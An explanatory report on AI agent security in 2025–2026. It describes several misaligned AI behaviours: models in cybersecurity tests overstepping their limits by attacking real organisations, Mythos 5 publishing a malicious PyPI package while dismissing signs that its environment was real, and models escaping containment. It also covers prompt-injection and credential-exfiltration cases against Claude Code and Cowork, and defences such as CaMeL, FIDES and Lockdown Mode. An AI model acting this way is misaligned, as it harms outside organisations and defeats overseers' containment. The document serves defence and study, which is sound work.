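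### Commands that ran before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders told Anthropic about three flaws that let a project trigger actions before the developer answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could name a command to run automatically. A developer who only wanted to review a stranger's code could run the stranger's command before seeing the question. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a problem of this kind that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111.

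Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat a newly opened project with as much suspicion as a request from the internet, even though its files are already on the computer.

The fix gives the developer a real choice, but it relies on one more approval request. A developer who opens new projects every day may click "yes" as automatically as the users who approved 93% of Claude Code's other requests. The fix also helps little against the worms that planted commands in agents' settings in 2026, because those worms could infect projects that developers already trusted. Once the developer trusts a project's folder, such a command runs outside Claude Code's sandbox with the developer's full access.

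### The request that a user pasted in

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attack could come through a colleague. The researcher e-mailed an employee a prompt and casually asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine list of steps, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

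Because all 25 runs used the same prompt, they show only that this request worked reliably. But an attacker needs only one that works.

As with auto mode, the model's defences had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. Some would have, but a careful one might have asked why a routine job needed to send credentials to another company.

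Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or by blocking the outside address. Claude Code's default settings only partly do this. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read credential files. The network filter would have blocked the request at first, but in the ordinary manual mode the employee could then have chosen to allow the address, and someone who had just agreed to run the prompt might well have done so. Companies can set an allowlist that users cannot extend, which would be much safer.

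After the test, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the prompt could reach an agent without anyone pasting it in. The team added a unique marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Files that left through an approved address

Anthropic released Cowork as a preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published a way to steal a user's files, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. If the user's folder contained a file with hidden instructions, that file could make Claude upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account.

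The virtual machine worked as Anthropic had designed it. Its filter allowed traffic only to a short list of addresses, which had to include Anthropic's API because Cowork could not work without it. The filter checked the files' destination, which was on the list, and let them through. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list was meant to protect users from this kind of theft.

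Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places where Claude could safely send data. It now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. The API runs the model but also stores files for anyone with an account, so Anthropic also allowed file storage when it approved the address for running the model.

The same is true of other addresses that coding agents need, such as GitHub, where Shai-Hulud posted stolen secrets. An approval may also cover functions that a service adds after it is put on the list.

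Anthropic's fix was to add a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes only API requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects any that carry an attacker's key. Anthropic could not do this check on its servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's software, and the session's token can be identified only inside the virtual machine.

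This fix closes the route through other people's Anthropic accounts, but not routes through other services. Anthropic already had a check for GitHub in Claude Code's cloud version. When Claude sends changes to GitHub, a proxy checks that they are going to the right repository and branch, and only then adds the user's real credential. This is much stricter than approving GitHub as a whole, though Claude could still leak a secret if the repository is public. Engineers have to write a separate check for each service, which is practical for the few that an agent uses constantly but not for hundreds of websites.

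Claude Code's local sandbox has no such check by default. Its proxy reads the destination's name but does not decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic warns that this may let data reach unapproved servers. Companies that need stronger protection can install a proxy that inspects the traffic's contents.

Anthropic seems to have been warned about the weakness in Cowork, though it presents the case as a risk it missed. The Decoder reports that Rehberger, the researcher who later hijacked auto mode, had found the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the problem but did not fix it. If that is right, Anthropic launched Cowork with a weakness it already knew about. Anthropic describes the new proxy only as part of Cowork's virtual machine, and the same API address is still on claude.ai's approved list.

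The company also concludes more broadly that engineers should prefer well-tested components to their own, since its hypervisors and gVisor held up while the filter it wrote itself let the files out. This is sensible advice, because outsiders have attacked the standard components for years, but it does not explain the Cowork case very well. The filter correctly followed rules that were wrong, so a well-tested filter with the same list would have let the same files through.

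Other companies' products had similar problems in 2026. In July, researchers found four coding tools in which programs outside the sandbox trusted files that the agent had written inside it, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. In October, Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. The flaw could let an agent send data to unapproved servers.

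When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Its current documentation says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", which fits the evidence better.

### Security software that could not see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers. It monitors programs for signs of an attack, such as an unexpected attempt to read stored passwords. When companies considered Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR could not monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that isolated Claude from the rest of the computer also blocked EDR from monitoring the activity inside it, so all of that activity appeared to come from one program.

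Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators collect records of Claude's activity afterwards. In June, Cowork's activity was missing from the company's audit logs and from its Compliance API, which administrators use to retrieve records of employees' work with Claude. By October the Compliance API included it. EDR still cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and it cannot monitor cloud sessions at all because they do not run on the customer's computers.

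Logs are a poor substitute for live monitoring because they come too late to stop a theft and may not reveal one. Anthropic notes that when planted text makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful request that the agent had permission to make. It therefore prefers to check what tools return before the model reads it, even though this slows the agent down and misses some attacks.

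This is a real drawback for a company with good security staff. The company gains a stronger barrier around the agent, but it has to rely on Anthropic's records to find out what happened inside it.

### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In January 2026 it published NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which treats three controls on coding agents as mandatory:

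- Block network connections except to destinations known to be safe.
- Block the agent from writing files outside the project folder.
- Block the agent from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are, even if the user would approve the change.

NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce these limits, because an agent's own software can check a command before it starts but cannot control the other programs the command launches. When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox broadly meets all three requirements for shell commands. It protects its main settings files even inside the project folder, and a developer cannot exempt one of them without turning off file protection altogether. NVIDIA also recommends applying the limits to everything the agent does, which Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not do.

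These controls would have helped with some of Anthropic's failures. A strict network rule would have stopped the credentials from leaving in the February test. The rule on configuration files prevents an agent from planting a command to run later, but it does not help when a project arrives with a malicious command already in its settings. NVIDIA lists this among the remaining weaknesses.

Blocking network access to arbitrary sites would not have prevented the Cowork theft. NVIDIA says this control stops exfiltration unless the attacker has additional exploits, but the Cowork attacker did not have to break the filter, because it allowed traffic to Anthropic's API. A sandbox that limits which sites an agent can reach also needs to limit what the agent can do at each one.

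NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, that the sandbox stop the agent from reading files outside the project. For a developer who publishes packages, this restriction seems as important as the mandatory controls, because the allowlist usually has to include GitHub and npm, so the network rule does little to protect tokens for those services. NVIDIA also recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires, preferably through a separate program that issues short-lived tokens.

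Another recommendation is to run agents in a full virtual machine, which protects the computer if the sandboxed code exploits a flaw in the kernel. But this also creates the problem Cowork's customers had with EDR, so a company that follows this advice needs another way to monitor the agent.

NVIDIA and Anthropic differ most clearly on approvals. In Claude Code, a user can approve a network destination for the rest of the session or for all future sessions. NVIDIA says agent software should never remember an approval, because an attacker could later use a permission that the user granted for a good reason. The Cowork case supports this concern, since the files left through an address that was allowed for a legitimate purpose. But asking every time produces more requests, and NVIDIA also warns that people who see too many start to approve them without reading.

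Asking for approval every time can work if the sandbox allows nearly all ordinary work, so that requests are rare. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design that gives each user a virtual machine, blocks the network by default and requires a person to approve every action that changes something. Asking every time is less promising there, because if an agent makes dozens of changes a day, the people approving them will probably become as inattentive as Claude Code's early users.

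## Security tests in which AI agents reached real systems

AI companies test how well each new model can break into computers, because they need to know what a criminal could do with it. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret text called the flag. Testers usually remove the filters that would block such work in a released product, so they depend on a sandbox to keep the attack away from real computers.

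In the summer of 2026 several organisations disclosed that this protection had failed. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later, and on 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a longer study of why the models acted as they did.

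### How Anthropic found the intrusions

The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, found three incidents the next day, and started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had contacted by the time of the announcement had not noticed the incidents.

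In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found runs that the first search had missed, including an intrusion from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic had overlooked the January intrusion for about seven months, even though it had a record of what the model had done.

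### A test network with an open connection

An outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises involved. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected without either company knowing. The models came across the connection while looking for the flag and did not have to get past any barrier to use it. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

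| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Administrator access to an outsider's machine, and one person's private details | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The invented company had almost the same name as a real one | Credentials and several hundred rows of the real company's data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
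| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a software package that did not exist | 15 machines and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company's system and files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Several of these models were stuck before they attacked anyone outside the exercise. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, it ended the task within four turns of losing its target. A working way to give up would probably have prevented at least that incident, and would have taken almost no effort to add.

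### The package that Mythos 5 published

Mythos 5 read in the exercise's documents that someone at the invented company regularly installed a certain Python package. PyPI had no package of that name, so the model decided to publish a malicious one and wait for the company to install it. It reached the internet around its 30th action but did not publish the package until around its 1,400th because it had trouble opening an account. At one point it tried to find money to pay for a phone number.

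Anyone could have installed the package while it was on PyPI, but few people had a reason to, because its name came from a fictional document and no working program could have depended on it before it existed. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were much more dangerous to the public because they could reach people automatically through software they already used.

Fifteen machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One of these companies had left working credentials where unknown code running in its scanner could read them, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Package worms also get their tokens by reading credentials left within reach of unknown code.

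PyPI's own security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another one when its session ended.

### Three causes

Of the three main causes, only the open internet connection was present in every incident. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. This seems right, since the models reached every victim over the internet.

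The matching name explains only the Opus 4.7 incident. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company's website. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the company and its users were real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it.

Anthropic replayed parts of this run, both unchanged and with small changes. The model acted against the real site in 69% of the unchanged replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A better name would have prevented this incident, and a list of permitted targets probably would have too.

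Mythos 5 discounted evidence that its surroundings were real. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic later showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described its surroundings as real in only about 1% of its actions.

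Recognising that the internet was real might not have been enough to stop the model. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original route to PyPI only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

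The research model tested whether the internet was real but wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later stopped after recognising a real company's name, and Anthropic presented this decision in July as an encouraging sign. But in replays from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

### Misaligned models or badly built tests

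In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). Outside security experts took a similar view. McKerchar had seen the Hugging Face breach as mainly a failure of containment. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, applies the same lessons to Anthropic's incidents.

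By September Anthropic had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, with reasoning biased towards continuing the task and a reckless willingness to cause harm to complete it. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

The September judgement is more convincing. An open connection explains how the models could reach outsiders, but not why they attacked them. If the tests alone caused the attacks, different models should behave similarly in the same test. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The exact rates mean little, because the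 software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, and models that said their surroundings were simulated were correct. But these problems do not easily explain such a large gap between models.

An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute also counts against a purely technical explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

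Anthropic blames some of Mythos 5's behaviour on how it trained the model. It trained two versions and released the one that employees had found more usable, whose training left out exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The September account reflects worse on the company than the July one did, which makes it more credible. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

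### Incidents at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that in the Hugging Face incident, models with reduced safeguards got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Outlook Business reports that they were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. Unlike Anthropic's models, they had to get past a barrier, so checking for connections left open by mistake might not have prevented the incident.

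On 20 September, during training rather than a security test, another OpenAI model got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

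OpenAI also disclosed that an internal model trying to cheat on a mathematical task had published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository, although no attacker had asked for it.

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

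### What the new containment would have changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different protections for models in research, models used by staff and models released to the public. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the rules in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

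OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The model works in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, and a further boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. A rule against internet access would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic already believed its exercises were offline. Several barriers are more useful, because one mistake should no longer open a path out.

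OpenAI had promised something similar in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It described controls designed so that compromising one part of the system would not by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI was still introducing these controls when the model reached the chatbot a month later, in September. It then added blocks in two independent layers, which would probably have stopped that connection.

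The boundary also needs testing, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI can fix those flaws, but there may be others. Continual testing might also have found the weakness behind the Hugging Face incident. The Opus 4.7 exercise had direct internet access, which a much simpler check would have revealed.

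Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the sandbox before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. Checking for a solution would not have helped when a target failed during the run, as happened with the Opus 4.6 version and the research model. Testers also have to list what the model may attack and tell it not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. These instructions would probably have helped, but their effect may fade in a long run. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it came just before the next action, and 40% when it came three turns earlier.

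If containment fails, a central system can stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself fails. The system works on the servers that run the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop into each program. If someone had given the order when a person acknowledged the alert on 20 September, the run could have ended less than 19 minutes after the model's first contact with the chatbot.

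A fast stop is useful only if someone or something notices the problem. Nobody was watching Anthropic's runs live, and they lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Live monitoring would have left plenty of time to stop Mythos 5 before it published the package. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

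OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Even a stop that takes 35 seconds is too slow to keep a password from leaking.

OpenAI's offline rule no longer applies once a model passes a safety review and employees start using it for their work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code. OpenAI requires more alignment tests before this stage and monitors all use for signs of data exfiltration, but the model still gains access to confidential material at the same time as the strictest containment ends.

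## CaMeL, Lockdown Mode and other designs that restrict where data can go

A useful agent usually needs private data and some way to communicate, so its users need limits that hold even after someone has fooled the model. One such limit, an allowlist, checks only the destination. Several newer designs also check where the data in an action came from and who may read it. Ordinary software makes these checks, so persuasive text has no effect on them.

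### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023, in which one model decides what to do and another reads text from outsiders. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its parts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague called Ben. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

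1. A planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Ben. The model writes it before anything opens the notes, so their text cannot affect it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. For the summary, the interpreter gives the notes to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores the summary as a variable and does not show it to the planning model.
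4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks those records. If Ben may not read the notes, the summary does not go out.

If the notes contain an instruction to e-mail them to a stranger, the quarantined model may be misled and write a bad summary. But it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that e-mails a stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can influence which of the planned branches the program takes but cannot add a new one.

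Separating the models is not enough when the program takes an important value from outside text. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, anyone able to edit the notes could change the recipient without adding a step to the program. To catch such cases, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and who is allowed to read it.

### How labels combine

This tracking is a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Each piece of data carries one label for secrecy and one for trust, and software checks the labels before the data is used or sent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for agents.

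When a program derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the "join" of the other two:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

Data derived from two inputs gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. If an outsider wrote either document, the whole summary is untrusted.

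This rule is restrictive for language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. The software has to assume it used everything, so a one-line answer from a model that has read a hundred documents gets the combined label of all hundred. In an ordinary agent, reading one stranger's web page would make every later action untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the reason for keeping outside text away from the planning model.

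### A file, a letter and an address

Suppose Ana asks an agent to send her company's price list to the contact named in a supplier's letter. The price list comes from the company's own records, so it is trusted, but only certain people may read it. The letter is untrusted because an outsider wrote it. The quarantined model finds the contact's address in the letter, and the address inherits the letter's "untrusted" label.

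Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The integrity policy permits an important action only if trusted data determined it. For a message, they suggest that trusted data should determine whether it is sent and to whom, while its text may come from untrusted sources. The confidentiality policy permits data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The decision to send came from Ana's request, but the recipient came from the letter, so the integrity check fails. The confidentiality check also fails unless the contact is one of the price list's permitted readers. A company can require both checks to pass or, as *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes, accept either one. It can also choose whether to refuse or ask the user when a check fails. In this table, the strict policy is to ask Ana when one check fails and refuse when both do.

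| Who supplied the address | May the contact read the price list? | Both checks required | Either check is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Ana | No | Ask | Allow |
| The letter | Yes | Ask | Allow |
| The letter | No | Refuse | Refuse |

The looser policy is reasonable in the middle two rows. If Ana typed the address, she presumably meant to share the file. If the address came from the letter but the contact is already allowed to read the file, a dishonest supplier gains little.

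In the last row, the letter is probably genuine, and the policy blocks a legitimate task. Labels record where the address came from, but not whether it is correct. The company could have the agent ask Ana here too. She can judge a question that names the file and the address much more easily than a long command, and if she confirms the address, the policy can treat her, rather than the letter, as the source of the address.

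### CaMeL's results and costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tools. To simulate attacks, testers plant an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports no successful attacks and a completion rate of about 30%.

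Both papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, and the *SecureClaw* test connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have affected CaMeL's score. *SecureClaw*'s own system completed 59 tasks. CaMeL also uses more tokens than an agent with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

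In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on and off, using two models. With the policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other. With them on, it completed 18 with each, a drop of nearly half.

The policies added little security in this test. CaMeL blocked the attack in all 588 completed attack runs with the policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 with them off. Most of the protection came from making the plan before reading untrusted data. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

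The policies still have value, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and nobody designed them to defeat CaMeL. Without the policies, nothing would stop the agent from sending the price list to whatever address the letter contained.

No labelling scheme can stop some attacks without also blocking the user's task. If a user tells an agent to pay the bill described in a file, and an attacker has changed the file, the harmful payment looks exactly like the one the user wanted, so the software must either block all payments of this kind or allow them all. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from what it tries to prevent, and Garby and colleagues say that four independent systems were left with the same kind of failures.

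### FIDES

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time like an ordinary agent, whereas CaMeL writes its whole program in advance. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model extract something from it.

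Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from outside text. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if an e-mail asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so the e-mail influences the plan by only one bit. A policy can allow this because one bit is too short to contain an instruction. The bit can still reveal a one-bit secret, as Schroeder de Witt warned.

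The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no feature. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policies were off and none when they were on.

| Agent | Policies | Average share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 84% |
| Ordinary agent | On | 42% |
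| FIDES | On | 50% |

These averages weight the four environments equally. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's stronger o1, because o1 was better at working with variables it could not read. Both models are old now, so current ones would probably lose less performance.

AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This makes the zero less impressive, because a company does not know in advance where attackers will write.

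FIDES also deliberately limits its guarantee to data that the agent passes on directly. An outsider could still infer information from the order or timing of the agent's actions or the size of its messages, so Lampson's covert channels remain.

### What followed in 2026

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes one plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show, and the quarantined model looks at the screenshots. *CaMeLoT*, from September, uses formal logic to check plans before they run.

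Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's label tracking that could let secret data pass as public. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that CaMeL's Python-based language made strong guarantees difficult. Garby and colleagues designed a new language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its label tracking is correct. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

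Randori gets some of that usefulness by letting the planning model mark particular outside data as trusted in advance, such as a file the user told it to follow. Both successful attacks relied on data marked this way. When the researchers removed this option in tests with two of the models, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% for one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% for the other. The samples are small, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

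Peters-Gill and colleagues studied teams in which one agent gives tasks to others. Using CaMeL on every agent can still leave the team open to attack, because text that one agent treats as data can reach the next as its user's instructions. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data separately between agents. On a team version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because CaMeL on each agent already stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, the case for multi-CaMeL depends mostly on an attack that the researchers built to show the weakness. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

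### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Tracking every value takes a lot of engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for people who design agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

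An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta credits Willison's "lethal trifecta" as an inspiration. Unlike Willison's, the rule's third property also includes changing things, so the rule covers attacks that delete or alter data too.

Meta gives three examples. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so a person has to confirm every booking, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it constructed. A research assistant can browse freely, but it works in a sandbox with little private information. An internal coding agent can change the company's systems, so it reads only material from approved authors.

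Meta's Rule of Two restricts a whole session, whereas FIDES restricts individual actions. Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise a customer's e-mail and send the summary to her manager. The agent has all three properties, so the Rule of Two would require approval. FIDES could let the agent send the message without approval, because Ana chose the recipient and the manager may read the e-mail.

Meta's rule has the advantage that a team can apply it to any agent before writing code, without labeling any data. It also allows an agent's capabilities to change within a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private files.

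The coding example is the least convincing. A large company may know who wrote each of its internal files, but most software depends on packages written by strangers. An agent that cannot read those packages' documentation or error messages will struggle to fix many bugs. Meta concedes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

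### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode mainly removes the ways ChatGPT can communicate with the outside. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it in February for large organisations, schools and healthcare providers. On 4 June, OpenAI began releasing it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

When ChatGPT opens a live web page, it sends the page's address to the site's owner, and an attacker can try to make ChatGPT include private data in that address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only saved copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. As a result, some pages are out of date or missing.

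According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. ChatGPT cannot fetch images from the web, and code written in its Canvas editor cannot use the network. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks actions in connected apps and live access to outside services when either conflicts with its protections.

It leaves several things open:

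- Planted text can still reach the model, for example in an uploaded file, and make its answer wrong.
- Organisations' administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and an app that can write somewhere an attacker can see may leak data.
- Memory, file uploads and the sharing of conversations work as before.
- Codex keeps whatever network access it had, so the setting does nothing for a developer worried about a coding agent.

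OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says it is "not necessary for most users". Willison liked the design because it does not depend on an AI system that an attacker could mislead. He also thought its existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data from a determined attacker.

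Willison's inference seems right, and it is compatible with OpenAI's advice. Most people are unlikely targets for a careful attack, so they may sensibly accept weaker protection to keep live browsing. A lawyer or doctor with clients' files has more reason to use Lockdown Mode, even if they aren't prominent. Users who turn it on can switch it off for a single chat, so they don't lose the other features entirely.

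Fixed rules can still contain mistakes. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November that OpenAI had patched a gap researchers found in Lockdown Mode.

### Claude's web-fetch rule

Anthropic chose a narrower restriction for the tool Claude uses to read web pages. Claude can still open live pages, but Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says it can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's message, the results of the developer's own tools, or earlier searches and fetches. Claude cannot fetch an address that appears only in its own output.

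This restriction blocks the common kind of theft in which planted text gets a model to build a new address containing private data. The software compares addresses regardless of why Claude requests a page, so the block works even if the planted text has completely fooled the model. The restriction also has little effect on usefulness, since people mostly want Claude to read pages that they or a search engine have found.

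Private data could still leak under this rule. Anthropic warns of "residual risk" and advises developers not to use the tool where Claude handles both untrusted text and sensitive data. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison noted that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, and any address in that text then counts as the user's own. In July 2026 he reported that a researcher had found a gap in the rule and that Anthropic had closed it.

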